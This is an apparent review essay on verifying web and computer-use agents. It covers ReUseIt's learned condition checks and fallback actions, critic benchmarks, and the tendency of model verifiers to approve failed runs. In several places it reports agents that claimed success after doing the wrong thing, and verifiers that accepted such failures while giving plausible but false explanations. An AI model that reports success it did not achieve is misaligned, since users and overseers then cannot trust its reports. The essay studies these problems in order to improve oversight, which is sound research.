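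The test's design may have caused some of these errors. The researchers counted every earlier screenshot as a failure, even though a menu that appears on every page is just as clickable in an earlier one. They explain the errors by saying that a still image can't show some important details, such as the blinking cursor that marks the field ready for typing, although code could have read from the browser which field was ready.

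In 2024, Wornow and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could not monitor itself well enough for business use. Their figures are now mainly of historical interest.

### "Readiness" and "observe" in written test cases

Software testers also have reason to check an agent's steps, because a wrong click during a test can make a working website look broken. In *On the Soundness and Consistency of LLM Agents for Executing Test Cases*, Salva and Taguelmimt (2025) studied agents that carry out tests written in ordinary language, such as "Click on European University" followed by "Assert that the page has links".

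Their program adds a "readiness" step before each action and an "observe" step after it. If either step fails, the test ends as inconclusive, so the failure is not attributed to the website.

Code first checks whether an action is ready to run. Before a click, for example, it checks that the item is on the page and is a link or a button. Before ticking a box, it checks that the box is there and unticked. If the conditions hold, the agent acts without calling a language model. Otherwise, a language model examines the elements on the page and decides whether the action can go ahead. The model can therefore approve actions that the code rejected, which is useful because simple rules miss many unusual but usable controls.

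The observe step is weaker. It combines the agent's own report of success with a test of whether the page changed. Salva and Taguelmimt noticed that agents sometimes reported success after doing the wrong thing, and only a later failed assertion revealed the error.

They tested eight open-weight models, running each test 20 times. Only Llama 3.1 70B did well at everything, averaging at least 98% accuracy on readiness, actions and assertions. Qwen 3 14B also reached 98% on readiness, but only 78% on actions. This is far better than GPT-4's result on possible actions in 2024, but the two can't be compared directly. The newer models worked largely from text extracted from the page, on a handful of websites, and accuracy doesn't separate false acceptances from false alarms.

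The study also measured consistency, meaning whether the same test gives the same result each time. If an agent does a job correctly with probability p, its score for that job is:

Consistency = 1 − 2√(p(1 − p))

An agent that is right half the time scores 0, and one that is right 98% of the time scores 0.72. An agent that is always wrong scores 1 because it is perfectly predictable, so a high score is not evidence that a verifier is good.

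The score for a whole test is an average over its steps, with the readiness and action scores multiplied together. This average can hide a very unreliable step. If nine steps are perfectly reliable and the tenth is a coin toss, the test scores 0.9, but its outcome may change in half of all runs. The estimates differed from the observed consistency by 11% on average. The difference was 2% for Llama and Qwen 3 14B, but 30% for Mistral Nemo, the weakest of the three models compared.

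Some of the inconsistency came from the wording of the assertions. One was that the term "Course" appeared four times. Some models interpreted this as exactly four and others as at least four, and the same model could switch between runs.

### Judging an action before it happens

Researchers have since trained models, usually called critics, specifically to judge single actions. In *Look Before You Leap*, Wanyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built GUI-Critic-R1, which examines an action before the agent carries it out. They argue for checking beforehand because some mistakes, such as deletions and payments, can't be undone.

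*OS-Oracle* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of such critics. A small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposed 738 actions on phones, desktops and websites, and human experts labelled each one right or wrong. The critic saw the task, the earlier steps, the current screenshot and the proposed action, and answered yes or no.

| Critic | Accuracy on all 738 actions | Accuracy on the 148 web actions |
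|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.2% | 59.5% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 68.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.6% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.3% | 54.7% |

These scores are low for questions with two possible answers. Each web score has a margin of error of about eight points, so most differences between them mean little. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was judging its own proposals and came last among these seven. GUI-Critic-R1 and OS-Oracle-7B both started from that model, so the extra training helped OS-Oracle-7B, at least on the full set.

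The question of whether an action advances the task was harder than a typical precondition check, though, because the critic needs to know how the task should be done. A check such as whether the passenger menu is open requires only the screenshot.

Wu and colleagues also let critics intervene in live runs. When the critic rejected an action, the agent had to propose another, up to three attempts in all. OS-Oracle-7B raised one agent's success rate on desktop tasks from 29.2% to 31.0%. GPT-4o, which answers the checks in ReUseIt, was often wrong as a critic and tended to lower the agent's success rate, as unreliable verifiers had done for the robots of 2023.

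OS-Oracle-7B was trained on about 160,000 correct actions and 150,000 wrong ones. Wu and colleagues created the wrong ones by corrupting correct recordings, for example by making the agent type before clicking on the field or click a button twice. *GAIA* (2026) criticises this approach, arguing that artificial mistakes don't resemble the ones that real agents make. Wu and colleagues have some evidence for their approach. A critic trained on their artificial mistakes reached 60.0%, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model and 55.4% for a critic trained on mistakes that GPT-4o had identified. But this only shows that GPT-4o's labels were poor. A better comparison would use real mistakes labelled by people.

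During training, the critic model also sometimes argued that an action was correct and then answered no. An extra reward for agreement raised the share of explanations that matched their verdicts from 90.5% to 99.6%. This made the explanations more useful to readers but didn't make the verdicts more accurate, as accuracy fell slightly from 66.1% to 65.3%.

### Comparing the screen before and after

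In principle, a critic can judge an action more easily after seeing its result. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026) reports how often two kinds of critic agreed with experts on 200 steps. A critic that compared the screenshots before and after an action agreed about 91% of the time, and one that judged the action beforehand agreed about 89% of the time. With 200 steps, that difference is too small to mean much.

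The difference between 68% and 89% does not show that critics improved in a few months. The 200 steps came from runs that the researchers had generated themselves, and agreement depends on how many of the steps were sound. If nine in ten were, a critic that always answered yes would score 90%. Neither figure comes with separate rates for false acceptances and false alarms, so readers cannot tell how much an agent could rely on the answers.

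Qian (2026) trained a critic, VisCritic, to recognise different kinds of failure, including actions that changed nothing and actions that hit the wrong target. VisCritic converts each small patch of the screenshots into a list of numbers and subtracts "before" from "after". It gives the most weight to the patches that changed most, then combines the result with the text of the action and the task. In a controlled comparison, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 84.6%, compared with 66.2% for a text-only critic using the same language model.

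This addresses the main gap in the ECLAIR test, since pressing the wrong plus button means hitting the wrong target. But weighting the largest changes could be a drawback on a travel site, where a counter going from 1 to 2 changes far less of the screen than a rotating advert. Most of the training failures were also artificial. Qian paired screenshots with the wrong action, swapped in screenshots from other runs and, like Wornow and colleagues, used almost identical pairs. The automatic error-type labels matched human labels in only 81.4% of 500 cases.

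Newer systems also address the blinking cursor that GPT-4 had trouble with. *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents* (2026) includes typing into a field without first selecting it as one of the 12 kinds of error in its training data. *EchoPath* (2026) tells its verifier not to infer success from "assumed keyboard focus". The verifier may report success only if the new screenshot directly shows the expected result or if non-visual evidence supplied to it proves that result.

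EchoPath's verifier can also answer that an action has made progress, is still pending or is blocked. If it could only answer yes or no, both answers would be wrong while a slow page was still loading. *Don't Act Blindly* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) lists slow networks and late page rendering among the main causes of failures that agents don't detect.

Reading the screen more accurately would prevent only some of the remaining errors. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) analyses 65 steps that a critic misjudged in computer tasks. Of these errors, 27 came from too little knowledge of the program, such as judging the password manager to be the right place to change cookie settings. Another 15 were misreadings of the screen, such as taking a filter to be on when it was off or missing that a click had not registered. In 12, the critic overlooked something the user had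 asked for, such as that an item be on sale.

A narrow question would help with the first and largest group. A verifier can check whether the cookie settings are open without working out that they are the right place to go. But whoever writes the question must know this, and must also remember to ask whether the item is on sale.

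## ReUseIt and its checks learned from failed runs

Liu and colleagues designed ReUseIt for tasks that people repeat with small changes, such as a flight search with new dates every month. The system takes its yes/no questions from an agent's own failed runs. If the agent has failed several times at the passenger menu, that is a good place for a check, and nobody has to predict the problem. ReUseIt also takes fallback actions from successful runs and attaches them, along with the checks, to a written plan. The researchers call the result a workflow.

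Before ReUseIt, *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) had web agents reuse routines from earlier tasks. A version that kept learning as it worked beat rival methods by 8.9 to 14.0 percentage points on unfamiliar tasks, websites and subject areas. ReUseIt adds a test at the steps where the agent tends to fail, and an instruction for what to do if the test fails.

### Six people correct the agent's plans

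Before building ReUseIt, Liu and colleagues asked six people who used language models every day to work out why an agent had failed and to correct its plan. Each person examined three failed tasks, with a screen recording and the plan the agent had followed. The plans came from Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research web agent that can condense a successful run into a list of major steps.

Participants took about 15 minutes on average to find the problems in their three tasks and another 16 to write corrections. Diagnosis took roughly five minutes per failure, while the agent's flight search, for example, lasted under three. Participants still weren't always sure of the cause. One suspected that a search box had ignored a click but couldn't rule out a fault in the website.

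Most of the mistakes were small but ruined the task. The agent left out a filter, got stuck behind a banner, clicked something at random or did not press the search button. Two participants wanted the agent to confirm each critical action so that an error would not carry over into later steps.

The corrected plans raised the average success rate from 68.1% to 73.5%, a small gain for half an hour's work. Some corrections made the plans less reliable. For example, one participant's changes to the housing search plan lowered its success rate from 80% to 73%.

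Liu and colleagues observe that the two most successful participants had listed possible actions for the agent, along with clearer steps or recovery tips. But those two worked on searches for housing, pets and publications, while three of the others had flights, prices and news. Among these three, the participant who relied on checks reached 58.3%, the one who relied on more detailed instructions reached 70.0%, and the one who combined details, checks and recovery tips reached 75.0%. Three people are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the later benchmark showed a similar pattern.

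### Twenty runs to build one workflow

ReUseIt starts by making up variations of the user's task. GPT-4o, which also writes the rest of the workflow, produces one of each kind:

- An attribute variation changes a value on the same page, such as the destination or the date.
- A category variation switches a tab or option, such as from a one-way ticket to a round trip.
- A website variation moves the same search to another site, such as from Expedia to Google Flights.

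The agent attempts the original task and each variation five times, for 20 runs in total. Liu and colleagues chose five because that many attempts produced at least one success in their experiments. Without a successful run, ReUseIt has no plan and no fallback actions.

Five attempts may not produce a successful run on a difficult website. Given only the task description, the agent succeeded in 10% of its runs on the picture library Getty Images. If each run independently had that chance of success, five runs would all fail 59% of the time, and 20 would all fail 12% of the time.

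A flight search took 2 minutes 38 seconds on average, so 20 of them take about 53 minutes. Twenty searches of academic publications, at 46 seconds each, take about 15 minutes. These estimates cover only the runs. Running the searches in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computing.

With the task description alone, the agent succeeded 17.5% of the time, so it would need about 5.7 attempts per successful flight search. With the finished workflow, it succeeded 67.5% of the time and would need about 1.5. This would save roughly 11 minutes of running time per successful search, so after about five successful searches, the workflow would have saved as much time as it took to create.

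Magentic-UI's plan is a tougher comparison because it already succeeds 42.5% of the time, so ReUseIt would need about 23 successful searches to recover its 53 minutes. Both estimates ignore the time that checks and retries add to each run, and the second also ignores the runs needed to learn the simpler plan. Building the workflow would hardly be worthwhile for someone who books two holidays a year.

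### Failures become checks, successes become fallback actions

GPT-4o writes the checks from the messages the agent left during its failed runs. These messages describe each action and the state of the page afterwards. GPT-4o is prompted to look for cues such as "failed to", "didn't" and "couldn't", work out why the action failed, and write a rule in a fixed format: "Before or after performing {Action}, ensure {Condition} is satisfied." If the agent couldn't submit a form because the button was inactive, the rule might be to ensure that the button is active before clicking it.

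A weakness of this method is that it relies on the agent noticing its mistakes. If the agent presses the wrong plus button on the flight form and then writes "I couldn't set the number of adults", GPT-4o has a cue that something went wrong. It has no such cue if the agent writes "I selected two adults", though silent failures like this most need a check. GPT-4o might still find the error in the agent's description of the page, but an agent that has misread the page will probably describe it wrongly too. ReUseIt could partly avoid this problem by also comparing the pages in failed runs with those in successful ones.

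The prompt also requires general rules that prevent "the same class of failure across different inputs or contexts". GPT-4o must not include "any concrete or literal values", such as names, dates, numbers or web addresses. The workflow therefore contains a condition such as "the field shows the requested number of passengers" instead of "the field shows 2 adults".

One workflow can then handle both this month's search and next month's. But the system has to supply the missing value when it runs the check, because a screenshot doesn't show how many passengers the user asked for. General wording can also make a condition too vague, as in "the passenger count is correct".

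To write the fallback actions, GPT-4o compares the failed step with the same step in successful runs. It looks for the clicks, typing or navigation that made the step succeed, then writes an instruction of the form "Retry {Action} by performing {Fallback Action}." If typing a date failed but choosing it from the calendar worked, the fallback action would be to use the calendar. The ban on specific values also applies here.

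A final prompt inserts the checks and fallback actions into Magentic-UI's plan. Each step can have a check before the action, after it, both or neither. Steps where no run revealed a problem stay unchanged, which limits the number of questions the verifier must answer correctly. Some designers would go further and check only actions that change a stored record.

### The passenger step at run time

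In this format, the passenger step of a flight-search workflow could look like this:

- Condition check: Ensure that the passenger menu is open.
- Fallback action: Retry opening the menu by clicking the passenger field.
- Action: Set the number of passengers.
- Condition check: Ensure that the form shows the requested numbers of adults and children.
- Fallback action: Retry setting the numbers by using the plus and minus buttons in the row for each type of passenger.

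If the agent presses the plus button beside children, GPT-4o should answer no to the second check, and the agent then retries the step according to the fallback action. The fallback action mentions the minus buttons, so the agent has a reason to remove the child as well as add an adult. If the fallback action mentioned only the plus buttons, the child would stay on the form and the next check would fail too.

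After three unsuccessful retries, ReUseIt asks the user for help. GPT-4o first examines the condition, the agent's messages and the screenshots from every attempt, then writes a diagnosis of where the failure happened, why the attempt counts as a failure and which of the agent's actions caused it. The message also includes suggestions based on the fallback actions.

The user's reply becomes part of the workflow. If the user writes that the agent must make sure a menu is open before clicking, GPT-4o turns this into a condition check. If the user tells the agent to click a particular control, that click becomes a fallback action. The next run can then use the correction.

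Retrying a failed step doesn't help when an earlier step caused the failure. If the agent skipped a required field, for example, pressing the submit button three more times won't submit the form. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest saving checkpoints so that the agent or the user can return to an earlier step. That would work for a half-filled form, but restoring the agent's earlier state can't undo a payment.

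### Results on fifteen websites

Liu and colleagues drew 15 tasks at random from a benchmark by Skyvern, which makes a browser agent of the same name. One task was to find sushi restaurants in London at a certain price, and another was to list the next five rock concerts in New York. They generated three variations of most tasks but dropped three variations because CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots, had stopped every run of them.

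They compared ReUseIt with the same agent given less help. All four versions used GPT-4o:

| What the agent received | Average success rate | Standard deviation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 24.2% | 13.2 points | 16.9% to 31.5% |
| The task and records of successful runs | 41.4% | 14.8 points | 33.2% to 49.6% |
| The task and Magentic-UI's plan | 48.6% | 12.9 points | 41.4% to 55.7% |
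| The task and the full ReUseIt workflow | 70.1% | 16.4 points | 61.0% to 79.2% |

The standard deviations show how much the results varied between the 15 task families, each consisting of a task and its variations. ReUseIt's interval doesn't overlap with any of the others, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance differences between families.

ReUseIt's lead over the plan varied a lot between task families. ReUseIt succeeded 86.7% of the time on the Archive tasks, compared with 33.3% for the plan, but only 50% compared with 45% on the restaurant tasks. It failed more than half of its runs on Forbes. The results for single families are very imprecise because each family contains only a few tasks. For Bandcamp, the published 95% interval for ReUseIt extends from −37% to 217%.

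The records of successful runs helped mainly on the original tasks and less on the variations, presumably because a detailed record of one search contains many steps that don't apply to another. The plan leaves out much of that detail.

But the benchmark doesn't show how well a ReUseIt workflow handles new variations of a task, because the researchers built each workflow from runs of the original task and its variations, then tested it on the same family. The ban on literal values makes it harder for a workflow to contain memorised answers, but it can still contain details specific to one site, such as that the filters are hidden behind a button. A fairer test of reuse would build the workflow without using one of the websites, then test it on that website. Wang and colleagues did test their method across websites and subject areas.

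*SKILL.nb* (2026) warns that stored workflows can also "carry obsolete assumptions" after a website changes its interface. Its system keeps versions of each workflow and uses evidence from later runs to decide which steps should become code, which should remain written instructions and when to revise them. ReUseIt updates its checks when a user gives guidance, so an outdated check that always passes might stay in the workflow indefinitely.

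The advantage over a simple plan might also be smaller with a model newer than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. Liu and colleagues expect better agents to need less detailed workflows. Their agent took more random actions when it had fewer instructions. If a newer agent rarely acted at random, the checks would have fewer mistakes to catch.

### Checks without fallback actions

To find out what the fallback actions contributed, Liu and colleagues removed them and kept the condition checks. When a check failed, the agent could still retry the step up to three times, but it had to find its own way to recover. The success rate fell from 70.1% to 50.1%.

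This is only 1.5 points better than the plan alone. The differences between families are so large that the checks and unguided retries may have added nothing. The other 20 points of ReUseIt's 21.5-point lead appeared only when the agent also received the learned fallback actions.

| | Without learned fallback actions | With learned fallback actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Without condition checks** | 48.6% | Not tested |
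| **With condition checks** | 50.1% | 70.1% |

An obvious explanation is that the agent often doesn't know what else to do after a "no". If it fails to choose a date by typing and knows no other way, it may type the date again. Han found the same problem in an agent that acknowledged notes about failed actions and then repeated those actions. A fallback action gives the agent something different to try.

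The checks might also have been inaccurate. GPT-4o may have caught some real failures but interrupted other steps that had worked, so that the benefits and the damage roughly cancelled out. The success rates don't show whether the agent ignored good warnings or received bad ones.

Liu and colleagues didn't test fallback actions without checks. They could have added the same advice to the plan, for example "if typing the date doesn't work, choose it from the calendar", and left out the screenshot questions. The agent would then have decided for itself when to use the advice.

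This matters because a fallback action is also a good instruction for the first attempt. It records how the agent completed the step in a successful run. If the agent reads the whole workflow before it starts, it might choose the date from the calendar on its first try and never fail the check. Some of the 20 points could therefore come from better instructions rather than from recovery.

The records of successful runs are some evidence against this explanation, because they also show how the agent managed each step, yet the agent succeeded only 41.4% of the time with them. However, the records are longer and more specific than the fallback actions, so the agent may have had trouble finding the relevant information. If plans with fallback actions but no checks succeeded about 70% of the time, the checks would be unnecessary for these tasks. If such plans succeeded about 50% of the time, the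 checks and fallback actions would each depend on the other.

Liu and colleagues also tested the checks before and after actions only together, whereas the DKPROMPT experiment removed one kind at a time.

### Three jobs for GPT-4o

The benchmark results depend on GPT-4o's judgment as well as its actions, because GPT-4o also scored the runs. Liu and colleagues audited 45 of its verdicts, and the human rater agreed with 77.8% of them.

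Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because both the judge and the human passed more runs than they failed. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The judge passed 27 of the 45 runs and the human passed 29, so if their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on about 52.9% of runs:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.778 − 0.529) / (1 − 0.529) ≈ 0.528

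A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Liu and colleagues describe 0.528 as moderate to substantial.

We can work out what the judge's mistakes would do to the benchmark scores. In the audit it passed 79.3% of the successful runs and 25% of the failed ones. If it did so throughout, and s is the true success rate, the reported rate would be:

Reported rate = 0.793s + 0.25(1 − s)

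Solving this for s gives 83% for ReUseIt and 43% for the plan, so the real lead would be larger than the reported one, because the judge's mistakes make the versions look more alike when they affect all of them equally. But the same calculation gives about −1.5% for the agent with the task alone, which is impossible. Either the judge's error rates differed between versions, or the audit was too small to estimate them well.

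The audit may not have covered all four versions. Liu and colleagues say the 45 verdicts are 15% of the total, which implies about 300 verdicts, but five runs of every task with each version would produce more than 1,100.

If the judge was more lenient with ReUseIt than with the other versions, ReUseIt's measured lead would be too large. This could have happened because GPT-4o chose the actions, answered the condition checks and judged the final result. If GPT-4o tends to mistake an inactive filter for an active one, the condition check and the judge could both accept the same failure. A simple test would be to have people rate a few dozen runs from each version.

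Liu and colleagues did not measure how accurate the condition checks themselves were. They report neither how often GPT-4o answered no nor how many of its answers were right.

GPT-4o performed poorly as a critic of proposed web actions, which is a reason for caution about ReUseIt's checks. ReUseIt's questions are narrower, so its checks may well be more accurate. But three retries also give the verifier three more chances to accept a step that is still wrong.

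The accuracy of the checks would have been fairly easy to measure, because each check consists of a screenshot, a condition and an answer. People could have labelled a few hundred checks and calculated the rates of false acceptance and false alarm. Liu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's claims against several kinds of evidence, including screenshots, DOM changes and browser console messages, but ReUseIt uses only screenshots.

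### Nine people read the diagnoses

In a second study, nine people reviewed runs in which the agent had only the task, had Magentic-UI's plan, or used ReUseIt. The tasks were the six from the first study, including flight searches, pet adoption and news. Each participant examined six runs, using a screen recording, the workflow and the agent's message to the user. They explained what had gone wrong and could suggest corrections.

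Participants then answered three questions about each version: whether its messages helped them understand the agent, whether the messages helped them guide it, and whether the agent needed little guidance. For ReUseIt, 18 of the 27 answers were positive and one was negative. For the plan, 11 were positive and 10 negative. For the task alone, 4 were positive and 13 negative. ReUseIt did best on understanding, with seven of the nine participants positive and two neutral.

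Participants also wrote less guidance for ReUseIt, about 500 words in total compared with 735 for each of the other two versions. They gave ReUseIt 9 pieces of advice, averaging 56 words, and each of the others 17 pieces, averaging 43. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to the checks and fallback actions, which made the agent's problems easier to understand. But ReUseIt also failed less often on these tasks, so participants had less to correct.

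The guidance made little difference to the agent's performance. The ReUseIt workflows succeeded 86.5% of the time on the six task families without it and 88.6% with it. Most of the improvement came from the flight search, where the success rate rose from 67.5% to 76.7%. Participants saw nothing to improve in the workflows for product prices and publications.

In interviews, several participants said the checks showed them where to look. One said that "you don't have to watch the agent very carefully" if you know which steps are likely to fail. This helps someone supervising an agent, but it makes false acceptances more dangerous. A user who looks only at the steps ReUseIt flags will miss an error that the verifier accepted, or one at a step that has no check.

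Participants had similar trouble with the other versions of the agent. One complained that the agent often reported success when it had failed, and that its message then didn't help explain what had happened. ReUseIt gives more detail, but a detailed explanation can also be wrong. Several participants wanted to compare the agent's claims with what was on the screen. Liu and colleagues suggest labelling each reported action with its time and highlighting the control it used.

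The study doesn't show whether people found errors faster with ReUseIt. In the first study the researchers timed the participants, but in the second they reported opinions, the amount of guidance and its effect on later runs. The participants were reviewing recordings of finished runs, and somebody answering email while an agent works in another tab might read the messages less carefully, or ignore them after a few false alarms.

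Liu and colleagues also did not test whether ReUseIt's diagnoses were correct. Participants found them helpful, but a plausible explanation can seem helpful even if it identifies the wrong step. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* shows how to measure correctness. Its researchers had people mark the failures in 115 unsuccessful runs from three sources, then compared their debugging system, AgentRx, with prompting a language model to explain what had happened. AgentRx was 23.6% better at locating the failure and 22.9% better at identifying its cause. ReUseIt also gets its diagnoses by prompting a language model, but its prompt includes the condition that failed, which should make the failure easier to locate.

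## Why vision-language verifiers say yes too often

ReUseIt's checks have no published error rates, but other researchers have measured the errors of models that judge whole runs. These models wrongly approve runs far more often than they wrongly reject them. Andrade, Cha and colleagues call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). A verifier with this bias tends to accept flawed behaviour as correct, and often gives a plausible explanation for doing so.

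### Measuring the lean

Andrade and colleagues collected about 1,300 runs by two agents. One, built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 47% of 910 tasks on VisualWebArena, a set of practice websites for shopping, classified ads and forum posts. The other, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 22% of its desktop tasks.

Twelve models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and Meta then judged the runs. Each verifier received the task, the screenshots and the actions, but not the agent's reasoning. It answered "success", "partial success" or "failure", and only "success" counted as approval. The researchers checked these verdicts against the benchmarks' own scoring programs, after fixing faults in VisualWebArena's. On a separate set of runs, the repaired programs matched human experts' judgments 98% of the time, up from 85% before the repairs.

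These are the results for six of the verifiers on the web tasks:

| Verifier | Failed runs it accepted | Successful runs it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 69% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 41% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 17% |

Andrade and colleagues write that verifiers caught as few as 50% of failures, but in their own results Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite caught only 26%. GPT-5, the strongest model, accepted the fewest failures. All these models are more than a year old, so current models may well do better.

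The researchers also calculated a single number for the lean, the average difference between the verdict and the truth when success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If s is the agent's true success rate, then:

Bias = (1 − s) × false acceptance rate − s × false alarm rate

For GPT-5 this is 0.53 × 0.29 − 0.47 × 0.17, or about 0.07, so its verdicts overstated the agent's success rate by about seven percentage points.

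Models favouring their own work can't fully explain the bias, because OpenAI's models also accepted many of the Gemini agent's failures. The agent's quality also mattered. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 72% of the failed runs by the Gemini 2.5 agent but 58% of those by a weaker agent built on GPT-4o, presumably because a stronger agent's mistakes are more plausible.

### Why more reasoning did not remove it

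Having the verifier reason before it answers reduces false acceptances, but many remain. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an explanation before its verdict, it accepted 53% of the failed web runs instead of 56%. Extended reasoning, in which the model works through the problem at length before answering, reduced this to 45%. Taking a majority vote of eight answers made almost no difference to either version.

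The explanations often just defended the wrong verdict. In one task, the user wanted the cheapest deodorant in a category with the word "killer" on the packaging. The agent searched for it, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The verifier explained that the agent had added the cheapest matching deodorant, although the agent had never compared prices. In another task, the agent had to find the location of an item in a classified ad and answered without opening the ad. The verifier approved because the location was "given on the product page", which the agent had not visited. (The answer happened to be right.)

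Voting helps when a verifier's errors are random, but this verifier's errors were not. A single answer was right 91% of the time on successful web runs and only 48% of the time on failed ones. If a model would approve a particular failed run six times out of eight, voting makes the wrong approval more likely.

Asking for a score from 1 to 10 didn't help much either. 74% of runs received a score at the very top of the scale, so the scores did little to separate good runs from bad ones. Sampling eight verdicts per run and using 605 labelled runs to choose how many approvals should count as a pass worked better. False acceptances fell from 59% to 32%, but false alarms rose from 8% to 23%. This method also requires hundreds of reliable labels, and anyone who has those for their own tasks may not need a model to judge the runs.

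Andrade and colleagues suspect that the bias comes partly from training on human ratings, which can reward answers people like over true ones. They didn't test this.

### Describing success before seeing the run

Their remedy, self-grounded verification, makes the model describe how to do the task properly before it sees what the agent did. Their opening example is a request to add the least expensive opaque phone case to a shopping cart. The method has two steps:

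1. **Describe.** The model receives the task and a screenshot of the starting page, but nothing else from the run. It describes how people usually do such a task. For the phone case, this might include sorting the results by price and checking that the case isn't see-through.
2. **Judge.** In a separate call, the model receives the task, its own description and the whole run, and gives a verdict. If the agent simply took the first case in the search results, the model can see that it never compared prices.

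In the phone-case example, an ordinary verifier approves the flawed run, while the two-step verifier rejects it and the agent goes back to correct its work.

For the deodorant task, the model's description included sorting by price, checking the packaging and going through the checkout. It then judged the run a partial success because the agent had neither sorted the results nor checked for the word "killer". It didn't mention that the agent had also skipped the checkout, the last item in its description.

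Most of the benefit comes from separating the description from the verdict. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote both in a single answer, it still accepted 51% of failures. It could already see the run and tended to describe whatever procedure the agent had followed. Splitting the same instructions into two calls reduced the rate to 33%, and a dedicated prompt for the first call reduced it to 29%.

The source of the description mattered less. A weaker model's description worked almost as well, with the verifier accepting 31% of failures, and combining descriptions from three companies' models lowered the rate to 24%. Giving the ordinary verifier a web search tool instead did not help.

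### What the stricter verifier gained and cost

GPT-4.1 Mini improved the most on the web tasks, accepting 38% of failures instead of 69%. For GPT-5, the rate fell from 29% to 19%. Averaged over web and desktop tasks, the best gain in failure detection was 25 percentage points.

The verifiers also rejected more successful runs. GPT-4.1 Mini's false alarms rose from 6% to 16%, and GPT-5's from 17% to 19%. GPT-5's bias was then only about one point because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, but it still misjudged 19% of failures and 19% of successes.

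Some false alarms were defensible. If an agent buys the first search result and it happens to be the cheapest, the scoring program records a success, but the stricter verifier rejects the purchase because the agent never checked that it was the cheapest. Other false alarms did damage, as in one task where either Ohio or Pennsylvania was an acceptable answer but the verifier required the cheapest option across both states. The agent had been right the first time, then ran out of steps trying to make the comparison.

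The researchers had the verifier send feedback to an agent during its run to test whether better verdicts improved the agent's work. The verifier sent feedback whenever the agent tried to finish a web task, and every five steps on desktop tasks.

| | Web tasks completed | Desktop tasks completed | Tokens used on web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 45% | 22% | 1× |
| Ordinary verifier | 46% | 24% | 1.5× |
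| Self-grounded verifier | 54% | 27% | 2.2× |

Tokens are the units of text and image data that models process and providers charge for. The ordinary verifier increased token use by half and gained one point on the web tasks. The self-grounded verifier gained nine points, but each completed task used about 80% more tokens than with no verifier. Its false alarms turned only 0.8% of tasks from successes into failures, because the agent usually checked its work again and reached the same answer.

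### Ninety per cent accurate and no use at all

Agreement bias is easy to miss if researchers report only accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. If 90 out of 100 actions succeed, a verifier that always says yes is 90% accurate but never catches a failure. In general:

Accuracy = s × (1 − false alarm rate) + (1 − s) × (1 − false acceptance rate)

When s is 0.9, the false alarm rate affects accuracy nine times as much as the false acceptance rate. GPT-4's approximate error rates in the ECLAIR test, 1.5% false acceptances and 15% false alarms, would give an accuracy of 86%. It would catch nearly all failures but score lower than a verifier that always says yes, which would be 90% accurate.

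The verifier would still wrongly reject 13 or 14 of the 90 good actions, so more than half of its "no" answers would be false alarms. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the agent does after a "no".

Precision, the share of the verifier's approvals that are correct, also depends on how often the agent succeeds. The verifier that approves everything has 90% precision here and perfect recall.

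### Comparing model judges with experts

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison between model judges and people. Six experts on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by four agents, covering 351 tasks from five benchmarks. They recorded whether each run had succeeded, whether it risked side effects and whether the agent had got stuck repeating actions. A second expert reviewed one agent's runs on one of the benchmarks and agreed with the first about success 89.3% of the time.

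Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges, and none reached 70% precision. The best, GPT-4o reading the final page as text, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of the runs it accepted had failed. We can calculate its false acceptance rate, the share of failed runs it accepted, from the published figures. The experts passed about 295 of the 1,106 runs used for testing. GPT-4o accepted 83.1% of these, or 245, and at 69.8% precision it must also have accepted about 106 of the 811 failures, a false acceptance rate of about 13%. With the same error rates, its precision would have been 98% if nine in ten of the runs had succeeded.

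The 13% rate is much lower than the 48% that Andrade and colleagues found for GPT-4.1, a newer model. They argue that the runs in *AgentRewardBench* were easier to judge because the agents were weaker and bugs in the test software caused obvious failures, such as long loops and "page not found" errors. A verifier's error rate thus depends partly on which agent's failures it is judging, and it can rise as the agent improves.

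Lù and colleagues' judges could read the agent's reasoning, and it often misled them. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another experiment, GPT-4o mini's precision was 64.5% when it saw the final screenshot and 60.7% when it had only the agent's actions and reasoning, so most of its verdicts apparently didn't depend on seeing the page. Its precision was 62.1% when it had both the screenshot and the page's text, so adding the text didn't help.

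The benchmarks' own scoring programs made the opposite mistake, rejecting 44% of the runs that the experts had passed. One program rejected a run because the agent answered in a full sentence and the program accepted only "Acadia National Park".

Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft Research and the browser company Browserbase, compared their own verifier with two earlier ones in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*. WebVoyager accepted at least 45% of failed runs and WebJudge at least 22%, while their own verifier accepted between 1% and 8%. It also agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

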